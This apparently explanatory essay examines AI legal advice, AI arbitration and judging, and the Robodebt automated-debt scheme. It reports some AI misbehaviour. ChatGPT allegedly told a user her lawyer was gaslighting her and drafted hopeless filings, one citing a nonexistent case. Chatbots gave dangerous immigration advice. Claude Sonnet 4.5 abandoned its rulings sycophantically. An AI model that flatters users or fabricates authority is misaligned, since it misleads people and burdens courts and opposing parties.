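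To judge the quality of the advice, which these figures don't measure, the researchers asked four attorneys to read ten conversations each. The attorneys found much of the advice incomplete or misleading, and some of it dangerous. In immigration cases, the chatbots gathered too little information about the users' circumstances and goals, and some of the steps they suggested could have made migrants more visible to officials trying to deport them. Other chatbots asked for sensitive information that they didn't need. The attorneys read only 40 conversations and had no human advice for comparison, so their review can identify kinds of mistakes but can't show how common they are or whether lawyers make fewer.

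### Mistakes that someone can check

The attorneys worried more about what the chatbots failed to ask than about invented court cases, the best-known failure of legal AI. This fits a broader pattern that *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes as a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones.

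Advice to a party includes both kinds of task. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, and a spreadsheet can check the arithmetic in a decision tree. Developers can use such checks to find mistakes and train models to avoid them. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites tests from 2024 in which GPT-4 gave inaccurate answers to 43% of legal queries and the best specialised tool invented material in 17%. Those figures are too old to describe current models.

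It is much harder to check whether the manufacturer should have settled, since a sensible refusal can still end in a loss. Better performance in mathematics or programming is therefore weak evidence that a model gives good advice about settlement. However, Zhang and colleagues compiled lists of questions that make part of a client interview checkable, and developers could train models on similar lists. A list could include "What will the trial cost you?" and "Could you afford to lose?", but it couldn't supply the right answers.

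### A simulated decision for one party

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of private dispute resolution, announced a more structured tool, the Resolution Simulator, on 4 March 2026 (American Arbitration Association, 2026). It gives one party a simulated, non-binding decision in its dispute without a human arbitrator. The simulator uses the same technology as the AAA's AI Arbitrator, a separate service that drafts real awards for a human arbitrator to review. The developers trained that technology on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

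The party uploads the claims, counterclaims, evidence and legal authorities for both sides. The software identifies and summarises the issues, and the party can correct the summaries. The software then analyses each issue, with references to the documents, and produces a decision like one an arbitrator might write. The announcement mentioned only construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents. The product page, American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator*, gives an August launch and adds commercial disputes, but excludes international disputes and those between healthcare providers and insurers.

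The process deals with some of the problems of an open-ended chat by requiring material from both sides and showing the user which issues it has identified before it reaches a conclusion. But the user supplies the opponent's case as well as their own. The haulage firm's lawyers may have a witness or an argument that the manufacturer has never heard of, and the manufacturer may unintentionally present the firm's position at its weakest. The AAA describes the tool as "neutral by design", but it can't take account of evidence it hasn't been given.

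The tool forecasts how an arbitrator might reason, so its task is predictive. Yet the association's one-page overview, *Resolution Simulator Powered by the AI Arbitrator* (2026), says legal teams need to answer a prescriptive question, whether arbitration, mediation, litigation or early resolution is the right path. A simulated decision isn't enough to answer that. If the manufacturer received one that awarded it $1,000,000, it would still need to know how likely that result was, what the case would cost and how much risk it could bear. Bertsimas and Kallus found that treating a single predicted result as certain is inferior to weighing all the possible results. The product page distinguishes the Simulator from software that quantifies risk and analyses litigation costs.

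The manufacturer's case would be a poor fit in any event, because much depends on whether a court believes the production manager. In a dispute about unpaid invoices, where most of the evidence is in documents, a party could use a simulated decision to find a weak argument before paying to file a claim. The association's descriptions of the tool do not include figures on how often simulated decisions match real ones, and a party would want those before relying on it.

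### The Nippon Life suit

On 4 March 2026 the US subsidiary of a Japanese insurer sued OpenAI in Chicago over allegedly bad advice ChatGPT gave Graciela Dela Torre, a former claimant. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists the claims as interference with a contract, abuse of process and unlicensed practice of law. The insurer wants $10.3 million and an end to ChatGPT's legal services, according to The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance's U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026).

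The complaint by Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) gives the insurer's version of events. Dela Torre had sued over disability benefits that the insurer stopped paying in 2021. In January 2024 she settled, giving up all related claims in exchange for a payment, and the court dismissed the case permanently. A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen it. He replied that the release she had signed prevented this. She allegedly uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case. The insurer says ChatGPT drafted the motion.

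The insurer says 21 more motions followed in that case, along with a subpoena and eight notices and statements. Dela Torre then added the insurer to a second lawsuit and filed dozens more documents there, one of which allegedly cited a court decision that doesn't exist. The insurer claims ChatGPT drafted these documents, partly because their phrasing, layout and symbols resemble ChatGPT's. Dela Torre also described ChatGPT in a filing as a tool for people representing themselves, as she was.

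On 13 February 2025, the court in her first case denied her motion to reopen it, writing that her second thoughts "are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". The ruling doesn't establish what ChatGPT told her or whether OpenAI is responsible.

OpenAI asked the judge in May 2026 to end the insurer's suit, arguing that complaints about misuse should be directed at the users, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that widens access to justice and argues that it can't have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. The insurer replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on 9 October 2026, and no court had found OpenAI liable.

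If the insurer's account is accurate, the conversation went wrong at the first question. Dela Torre asked about her lawyer's manner, and the answer couldn't show whether he was right about the law. A good adviser would have told her that the court would almost certainly deny the motion and that filing it might break the settlement. The adviser might also have asked what she hoped to achieve and whether she had a claim against her former lawyer instead.

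OpenAI has prohibited the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice since October 2025, according to The Japan News. In the audit by Escher and colleagues, OpenAI's models still gave such advice at an average rate of 76.1%, the highest of any company. However, the researchers tested the models outside the consumer app, which may have further safeguards.

### When the alternative is no advice

Dela Torre rejected his lawyer's advice, but many people have no lawyer at all. Kieslich and colleagues cite research showing that roughly two-thirds of Americans face some kind of legal conflict over four years. For a small claim, a lawyer may cost more than the sum at stake.

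Mediocre advice can easily be better than none when a mistake costs little. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's $1,500 deposit, and filing a claim costs $75. Without advice, the tenant gives up and gets nothing. A chatbot tells her how to file and says she has a good chance of winning. If her chance is 50%, filing is worth $675 to her on average, after the fee. Even if the chatbot greatly overestimates her chance and it is only 20%, filing is still worth $225.

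An immigrant without legal status, by contrast, might be better off with no advice at all. If a chatbot persuades him to file a hopeless application, he may draw the attention of officials who would otherwise not have noticed him, and withdrawing the application won't undo that. The argument from access to justice is therefore strong for small, reversible decisions but weak for those that could make someone lose a home or the right to stay in a country.

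The evidence on results is mixed. Vos reports that his colleagues find many AI-generated court documents from people without lawyers better than what such people used to submit. More people are also bringing cases, which he regards as improved access to justice. Escher and colleagues report that the number of people filing without a lawyer in US federal civil courts is more than 50% above earlier averages. But a rise in filings is little evidence of how many of the new claims deserve to succeed. Escher and colleagues also cite evidence that litigants who draft documents with AI get worse results. This may be because AI encouraged people with weaker cases to file, rather than because it harmed their cases.

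A chatbot's advice can also burden people other than the user. A landlord who did nothing wrong has to answer the tenant's claim, and the insurer says it has spent heavily fighting a dispute it had already paid to settle. Someone who considers only the user when comparing a chatbot's advice with no advice would miss these effects.

The user makes the final choice in all these cases, so none is formally an unaided decision. But this may be a weak safeguard, because a tenant who follows instructions she can't assess has approved the decision without really judging it. Escher and colleagues cite research finding that people without legal training struggle to verify what a chatbot tells them, and that they often don't try or simply ask another chatbot.

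Legal aid organisations could provide some of the missing judgement. In a field study that Kieslich and colleagues describe, researchers gave legal aid professionals access to AI tools for a month. Of those who responded, 90% reported being more productive and 75% planned to continue using the tools. If the productivity gains are real, the same staff could advise more people, with a trained person still looking at each case. However, the figures are self-reported and don't show whether clients got better results.

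## AI in place of a judge or arbitrator

The losing side in a lawsuit can't ignore a judgment the way a client can ignore a chatbot's advice. Some judges already use language models in their work. Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal spoke in September 2023 about drafting opinions with help from generative AI (Avery 2026). A year later Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked why judges couldn't use ChatGPT to find the ordinary meaning of words, a question that Kieffaber (2026) compares to the moment a computer beat the world chess champion. Newsom had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*), though the answer didn't affect the outcome of the case.

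In both examples, a person still decided the case. A more basic objection to replacing the judge with an AI system is that predicting a ruling doesn't justify it.

### A forecast is not a legal reason

Suppose the manufacturer's suit over its ruined machine goes to trial, and the judge has a program that forecasts rulings. It predicts that a court would find the haulage firm liable, and 80% of its past predictions of liability were right. The manufacturer could use that figure to decide whether to settle. But the judge has to give the firm a legal reason why it must pay, and a prediction that most judges would rule that way doesn't provide one.

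Bex and Prakken (2021) go further in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, arguing that the judge can't even infer from the 80% what her colleagues would probably do in this case. The figure comes from a set of test cases and applies to future cases only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the program was right for the right reasons. Even then, it describes a group of cases, and the judge knows much more about this one than what the program predicted.

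Bex and Prakken compare relying on a program's overall accuracy in a single case to drawing a ball from an urn in which 80% of the balls are red and the rest are blue. Someone who knows nothing else should expect a red ball, but if they also know that the blue balls went in last and that nobody shook the urn, they should expect a blue one from the top. Similarly, a program might always be right in clear cases and often wrong in hard ones. The judge has to study the file to find out which kind of case she has, and Bex and Prakken argue that by then she can just as well ignore the prediction. They conclude that judges shouldn't use bare predictions in individual cases at all. A program that gave legal grounds might help, but the judge should then consider only the grounds, however accurate the program had been in tests.

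That conclusion goes too far. A judge who has read the whole file can still make a mistake, and if a program that is usually right disagrees with her, she has a reason to look again. Bex and Prakken fear that judges would feel pressure to accept the prediction and would think less hard. That is reasonable, but it depends on how judges behave, and their central point doesn't. A prediction may prompt a judge to reconsider, but she can't give it as the ground for her decision.

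They also reject the argument that a program need only outperform judges, as a medical program need only outperform doctors. A doctor and a program that look for skin cancer do the same task, and a microscope can show which was right. A program that predicts rulings does a different task from the judge's, and it succeeds even when the ruling it correctly predicts is wrong. If every judge followed the program, its accuracy would rise to 100% without any decision getting better.

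### Fewer mistakes in the long run

In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken concede that if research showed that judges make fewer mistakes when they always follow the program, they would see no principled reason not to rely on it, provided the courts aim to minimise mistakes over many cases. Similarly, a bank that wants to limit its total losses on loans relies on statistics about groups of customers, although each customer wants the bank to look at his own circumstances. Bex and Prakken consider it a question of legal policy whether courts should act like the bank.

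Suppose judges decide 100 of every 1,000 claims wrongly, and the program would get 70 wrong. Always following the program would mean 30 fewer wrong decisions. But some of the people it wrongly ruled against would have won if a judge had read their file, and they could fairly complain that nobody did. Bex and Prakken think that always following the program would very likely violate current procedural rules. If judges instead treated its prediction as one consideration among many, the reduction in mistakes might disappear.

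Counting the mistakes would also be difficult. In bail cases, researchers can check whether a released defendant came back to court. A contract dispute has no such test, so researchers would have to ask lawyers who should have won, and lawyers disagree. The concession is therefore hard to apply to cases where a more accurate judge would be most welcome.

None of this is an argument against parties using forecasts. Bex and Prakken say that a gambler betting on court decisions might do well to use a program's predictions, since the gambler often knows little else about the case. A company deciding on a settlement offer is in a similar position, although it usually knows more about the case.

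Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge can't answer "it is not clear" when the evidence is too thin to show what happened, and that rules on the burden of proof determine who loses in such a case. If nobody can show whether the haulage firm's driver or the manufacturer's own staff fastened the machine badly, the manufacturer will normally lose because, as the claimant, it has to prove its claim. Training on more legal texts wouldn't supply the missing evidence, so an AI judge would have to recognise that the evidence was insufficient and apply the rule instead of picking the likelier story.

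### When judges change the law

Judges also develop the law as they apply it. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896, the US Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. In *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, it unanimously held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. A program trained only on rulings from before 1954 would have learned from more than half a century of decisions that accepted "separate but equal", and could reasonably have predicted that the Black families in *Brown* would lose.

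In *Brown v. Board of Education*, a federal court in Kansas initially ruled against the families. It found that segregation harmed Black children but followed *Plessy*. A system that imitated past rulings might have reached the same result, and if it had also replaced the Supreme Court, nobody would have been there to overturn the decision.

The example has two weaknesses. By 1950 the Supreme Court had already ordered the University of Texas to admit a Black student to its law school, so a good forecaster might have noticed the trend. Human judges also took 58 years to abandon the reasoning of *Plessy*, which does little to show that they are reliable. But even a correct forecast that the Court was about to abandon a rule would not have shown that it should. The justices had to decide whether separate schools could ever be equal, which they could not do by counting earlier rulings.

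A language model can argue for a legal outcome as well as forecast one. For example, it can read Justice Harlan's dissent in *Plessy*, which called the Constitution "color-blind", and argue that the dissent was right. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, would not accept this as a solution. He argues that even a system that accurately predicted how a good judge would decide would get its answer from correlations between features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Greater accuracy can't meet this objection, because he objects to how the system reaches its answer.

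Most trial judges and arbitrators never face a choice like the one in *Brown*, so a country could let AI decide ordinary disputes and leave new legal questions to human appeal judges. But someone would still have to notice when an ordinary-looking dispute raised a new question, and an AI that followed *Plessy* in every school case might miss it. If later systems learned from the AI's rulings, past practice would become even harder to change.

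### Volokh's test for an AI judge

The best-known reply to these objections is to evaluate the system by its opinions rather than by how it works. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that if a system reliably writes opinions that people find sound, they should accept it as a judge. An AI judge would need to explain its decisions to be credible.

Volokh proposes a competition in which the program and, say, ten average performers do the same ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts grades the work without knowing who did it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. The standard rises with the job, so a program considered for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appeals judges. Volokh compares this with self-driving cars, which can be useful without being perfect because ordinary drivers aren't perfect either.

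The panel would grade an opinion by how persuasive it is. Volokh reasons that experts who find the argument for a result persuasive have in effect concluded that the result is correct. He therefore thinks an AI judge would be only slightly harder to build than an AI lawyer, since a program that can write good briefs could write the best opinion for each side and then choose the more persuasive one. Courts could first use it to draft opinions for judges, then let it decide cases itself if judges kept adopting its drafts. Volokh sets a different test for findings of fact. He expects AI judges would eventually require changes to federal and state constitutions.

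This answers much of what Bex and Prakken say about forecasts, because the losing party would receive legal reasons it could check and challenge. Volokh is also right that the comparison should be with real judges. His argument is weakest on persuasion. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes AI legal interpretation as "an attractive facade with nothing behind it". It argues that people accept judges' opinions because those opinions work forward from the legal sources to a conclusion. Volokh's program would instead start with each possible conclusion, write the best case for it, and keep whichever read better.

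Human judges may do the same more often than they admit. In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, called the gap between how judges justify decisions and how they make them the "paradox of the official story." AI models train on published opinions, so they learn from the official story. Posner also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. The same is true of people, but human judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressures, which he thinks would be difficult to reproduce.

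Hidden motives do the most harm when they favour one kind of party in case after case. A reader would never see such a pattern in a single well-written opinion. The pattern is easier to detect in AI, because researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times and change one fact, which would be impractical with a human judge.

### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent or departed from it. The case was a real one from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude wrote for Posner and Saran,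 who lightly edited it.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment decided cases much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not get the model to decide more like the judges. They called GPT-4o a formalist judge, meaning one that applies legal rules strictly.

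If the law makes a defendant's likeability irrelevant, GPT-4o did better than the judges. Posner is less sure, and asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. The experiment can't settle the matter because, with 31 judges split across four versions, only about eight saw each one. The results therefore provide much more evidence about GPT-4o than about judges.

In his lecture, Posner described another experiment, on the rules that determine which state's or country's law governs a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors. The AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes, which is a benefit for companies that want to know their legal position.

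Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the same question on a much larger scale. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced legal rules against fairness, but the models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to be just.

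Suppose a lease lets the landlord evict a tenant who pays late, and a tenant pays a day late because her bank made an error. A human judge might look for a way to honour the lease without making her homeless. A model that behaved like these three would either evict her or ignore the lease, depending on its instructions. Whoever wrote the instructions would then decide a question that the law now leaves to the judge in each case.

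The models were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would do than when asked to decide the case themselves. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same case depending on which task it is given. This supports Bex and Prakken's claim that predicting and deciding are separate tasks, and it means that a model's good score at forecasting rulings is poor evidence of how it would rule.

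The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Consistency is usually good, since two tenants with the same lease should get the same result. But a model that misreads a common clause may misread it in every case, whereas different judges would probably disagree about it, and their disagreement would reach an appeal court.

Other experiments suggest that models are sometimes easier to sway. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models act as jurors with different backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. Defendants' emotional statements could help or hurt them, first impressions were hard to change, and the simulated jurors' ideology and affinities affected their decisions. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) compared models with earlier results from people. The models were less prone to the halo effect, here the tendency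 to let a person's prestige affect other judgements about them. They were more prone to the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them.

The role a model is assigned may explain some of the difference. A model playing an appeals judge is supposed to apply precedent, while one playing a juror with a detailed personal background has been given reasons to react like a person. A court could not assume that a model that ignored sympathy in one role would ignore it in another. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the 2025 models that Katz and Zamir tested were also formalist, but developers have since released much stronger ones.

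### How far an advocate can sway a model

A judge has to listen to the parties without simply siding with the better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how well language models do this. Suttle and Lillis released their first results in April 2026 and later extended them.

The researchers chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Competent judges had disagreed about every case, so the researchers could not mark either answer as wrong. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, half for each side. Twenty judge set-ups, which included several models at two levels of reasoning effort, then received the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side. The researchers assigned advocates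 to sides at random, so an advocate should win about half the time before a judge that decides only on the merits.

No judge model met that standard. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and about 90% of the time. The table shows five of the twenty set-ups. In the second test, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the third, the model decided the case without any arguments, then decided it again after reading only an argument for the side it had ruled against.

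| Judge model | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Ruling changed when order reversed | Ruling changed after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two tests) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

A better advocate gained the least with GPT-5-nano (first column), probably because the model couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. Its ruling changed in 58% of trials when the order of the arguments changed. The three large commercial models at the top seem to have mostly kept to one view of the case, but the winner still changed with the order in at least one trial in nine. Some of these changes were ordinary inconsistency, because the models sometimes gave different answers even when the question was unchanged.

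Suttle and Lillis also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling in 11% of trials when it read a one-sided argument afresh, but in 55% when the prompt also included its own earlier decision and presented the argument as the user's reply. They attribute the increase to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 and Gemini showed no such increase. A court that let the losing party respond to a provisional ruling would need to test for this effect.

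Being open to persuasion is not a fault in itself, since a judge should change her mind if the haulage firm's lawyer finds a clause that everyone else has missed. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that legal content affected who won. They had two copies of the same model argue against each other, only one of which had the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, usually by a small margin.

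The experiment had no human judges for comparison, so it doesn't show that models are easier to sway than people. Rich litigants already hire better lawyers because they expect it to help. AI might narrow the gap between rich and poor litigants if both sides could afford the same model as an advocate.

The study also raises a problem for Volokh's competition. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side of the same case and said which would be more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%, while guessing would have produced agreement on about half. Experienced judges might agree more often about full opinions, but if they didn't, an AI judge could pass or fail depending on who sat on the panel.

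### A simulated civil trial

These experiments gave the models a tidy summary of the facts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce more of a trial in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*. They took 100 real Chinese civil cases and had language models play the judge, plaintiff and defendant. The models went through an opening, an investigation of the evidence, a debate and closing statements before the judge wrote its judgment. The judge could search more than 17,000 legal provisions and kept summaries of the earlier stages.

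Another model then compared each judgment with the real one and scored it, apparently out of 10. The result and the sums of money counted most toward the overall score.

| Judge model | Judgment written straight from the facts | Judgment after a simulated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.11 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek | 4.68 | 5.03 |
| GLM | 4.98 | 5.31 |

The simulated trial helped all three models, mainly in deciding who was liable and for what. They remained weakest at deciding amounts of money, with scores of 4.2 to 4.5. A score of about 5 is too low to call the judgments reliable, as Chen and colleagues do. Kimi-K2.5 graded every judgment, including its own, and no lawyer checked the grades.

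The judge model also received facts that the real court had established. In a test on 30 of the cases, removing these facts lowered the score from 5.47 to 4.95. A real AI judge would have to find the facts itself, so even the main scores probably overstate how well it would do. This kind of leakage also inflates the results of many forecasting studies.

Other changes in the 30-case test had similar effects. Presenting the evidence in a different order lowered the score to 5.09, telling the judge to care about closing cases efficiently lowered it to 4.89, and telling the judge to be impatient lowered it to 4.66. A stronger plaintiff raised the score to 5.82, while a stronger defendant lowered it to 4.91. Chen and colleagues suggest that a capable plaintiff makes the claims clearer. Another possibility is that plaintiffs won most of the real cases, so anything that helped the plaintiff brought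 the simulated judgment closer to the real one.

Better models scored somewhat higher as judge. With the other roles unchanged, GLM-5 and a large Qwen3.5 model scored 5.39, compared with 4.54 for a very small Qwen3 model. But scores didn't simply rise with model size, and newer models might do better still. The effect of the judge's instructions may be harder to remove. A court administration that wanted quicker decisions could change how every AI judge in the country decides cases by editing one sentence of those instructions.

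### The AI arbitrator

Volokh suggests testing AI judges in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. Because the parties have agreed, the objection that nobody should have to accept a machine's ruling is weaker, and most questions about the right to a human judge don't arise. Arbitrators' decisions, called awards, also don't bind later courts, so an arbitrator who follows past practice does less than a judge would to keep the law from changing.

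The American Arbitration Association began offering its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone. In such a dispute, a subcontractor might claim $80,000 for extra concrete work that the main contractor says it never approved.

1. Both companies have to agree to use the AI Arbitrator. If the contractor refuses, the dispute goes to an ordinary arbitrator.
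2. Each side submits its claims, its answers to the other side and its evidence, such as the contract, site reports and emails.
3. The software summarises each side's case, and the parties check the summary. The subcontractor could point out that it had missed an email approving the work.
4. The software analyses the issues and drafts an award with reasons.
5. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award.

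The summary is a sensible answer to a common complaint about human judges. Bridget McCormack, who leads the association, was previously chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, where she reviewed complaints that lower-court judges had failed to consider key evidence or to rule on parts of a case, according to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*. Parties who have corrected the summary at least know that the system has registered their arguments. They make their corrections before the software reaches a conclusion, which may be safer than inviting objections to a draft decision, given how readily Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its own rulings.

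Few other organisations could match the 1,500 or more construction awards in the system's training data, because awards are usually confidential. But those awards come only from disputes that didn't settle, and they include whatever mistakes the arbitrators made. A system that learns from them may become good at deciding construction disputes as arbitrators have, without always deciding them correctly.

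Systems like this could make decisions faster and much cheaper, according to the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's lecture. The saving depends largely on how long the human arbitrator spends reviewing the case. Suppose an arbitrator charges $500 an hour and would normally spend 20 hours on a dispute, for a fee of $10,000. If she reads the system's draft and checks its main points in 4 hours, her fee falls to $2,000. If she reads every document herself before looking at the draft, she might need 15 hours and charge $7,500. The parties therefore save more when she checks less, but if reviewers approved drafts too readily, the AI would effectively be deciding cases without human assistance.

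The documents-only limit excludes disputes that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth, as the manufacturer's does. If the contractor's site manager denies approving the concrete and the subcontractor's foreman swears he approved it, somebody needs to question them both.

Before agreeing to the AI Arbitrator, the subcontractor would want to know how often the human arbitrator changes the result in the draft, and whether the draft changes when the same documents arrive in a different order. Suttle and Lillis showed that a developer can measure the effect of document order by running each case only twice.

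### LaPaglia v. Valve

*LaPaglia v. Valve* concerns a human arbitrator's allegedly secret use of AI. LaPaglia, a customer of the video game company Valve, lost an arbitration against it under the association's rules. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, claiming that the arbitrator had relied on AI to write it. The association had not yet launched the AI Arbitrator.

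According to LaPaglia's petition, the arbitrator had told the parties about using ChatGPT to write an article, and the award contained facts that neither side had presented. The petition also cites a ChatGPT response identifying a passage from the award as probably AI-written. That is poor evidence, because language models can't reliably recognise machine-written text. The unexplained facts are more troubling, but a person could also have introduced them by misremembering the evidence.

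US courts can't set aside an arbitration award merely because it is wrong. The Federal Arbitration Act lets them do so on a few grounds, such as corruption, a refusal to hear important evidence, or an arbitrator's exceeding the powers the parties gave. LaPaglia relied on the last of these, arguing that he had agreed to a decision by a human arbitrator and that an arbitrator who hands the decision to a machine goes beyond that agreement.

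The argument depends on how much the arbitrator handed over. Asking ChatGPT who should win would change who decided the case, but using it to correct the grammar of a finished award would not. A party that knowingly chose the AI Arbitrator could hardly complain that software wrote the draft, but it could complain if the human arbitrator signed the draft without considering the case, because the parties also agreed to human review.

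## Automated decisions with and without human review

Parties to an arbitration have agreed to let someone decide their dispute, but public agencies can apply a program to people without their consent. In the 2010s, agencies in Australia and Michigan used programs to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of taking benefits they weren't entitled to, often without an official looking at the case.

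### How Robodebt created debts

Under Australian law, a person's income support depends on what they actually earn in each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the income people reported with totals that employers had given the tax office. Those totals often covered a whole financial year. The department's system, which became known as Robodebt, divided each total evenly among the fortnights in that period, a method called income averaging.

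Suppose Mia can claim A$500 a fortnight when she has no work, and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$100. (The real rules are more complicated.) In the first half of the year she earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. In the second half she has no work, correctly reports no income, and receives A$500 in each of 13 fortnights. She earned A$26,000 over the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

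| Fortnights when Mia had no work | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment in 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Mia owes nothing, but averaging her income gives her a debt of A$5,850, which a 10% penalty raises to A$6,435. According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it is obvious that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, so their averaged income is unlikely to match their real income.

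Averaging could also understate a real debt. If a man earned A$800 every second fortnight and reported none of it, his true overpayment would be A$4,550, but averaging would put it at A$3,900. Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman Richard Glenn, whose office investigates complaints about the government, found both overstated and understated debts (*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, 2017).

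Mia had only a poor chance to correct the mistake. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of a public inquiry's report, describes the process. The department wrote to people at the last address it had and asked them to explain the difference online. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters. If Mia didn't reply, the system averaged her income. Even if she logged in and correctly confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, the system could still average it. To prove her case she might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

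### What the officers had done before

The department had compared its records with tax data for years. The comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to Glenn, and officers investigated the 20,000 or so that seemed most likely to involve a serious overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to provide details. An officer who followed these steps would probably have learned that Mia had worked for only half the year.

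For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 reviews, nearly forty times as many. It stopped using its legal powers to get information from employers and left the people it was accusing to get it themselves. The aim, in the inquiry's words, was to reduce "and preferably obviate" human involvement. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen what would happen to the rest. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system, had debts based on averaging.

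Removing the officers only partly explains the false debts. For about a year before the online system, officers applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. An officer who had to treat averaged income as proof would have given Mia the same false debt that the program did.

People had also made the most serious mistake before the program ran. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

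The inquiry nevertheless called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. This is convincing because officers with time and legal powers would have discovered many of the false debts, and officers applying a bad rule by hand could not have produced 20,000 letters a week, as the system did from September 2016.

### The cost of Robodebt

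Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide. An inquiry called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

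The government promised to withdraw the debts and refund the money, and in 2021 it agreed to pay another A$112 million. The inquiry then uncovered documents suggesting that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. That claim never went to trial, but it led to a second settlement, which Justice Jonathan Beach approved on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). They will share about A$440 million, because A$35 million of the compensation will go to a company that helped fund the litigation.

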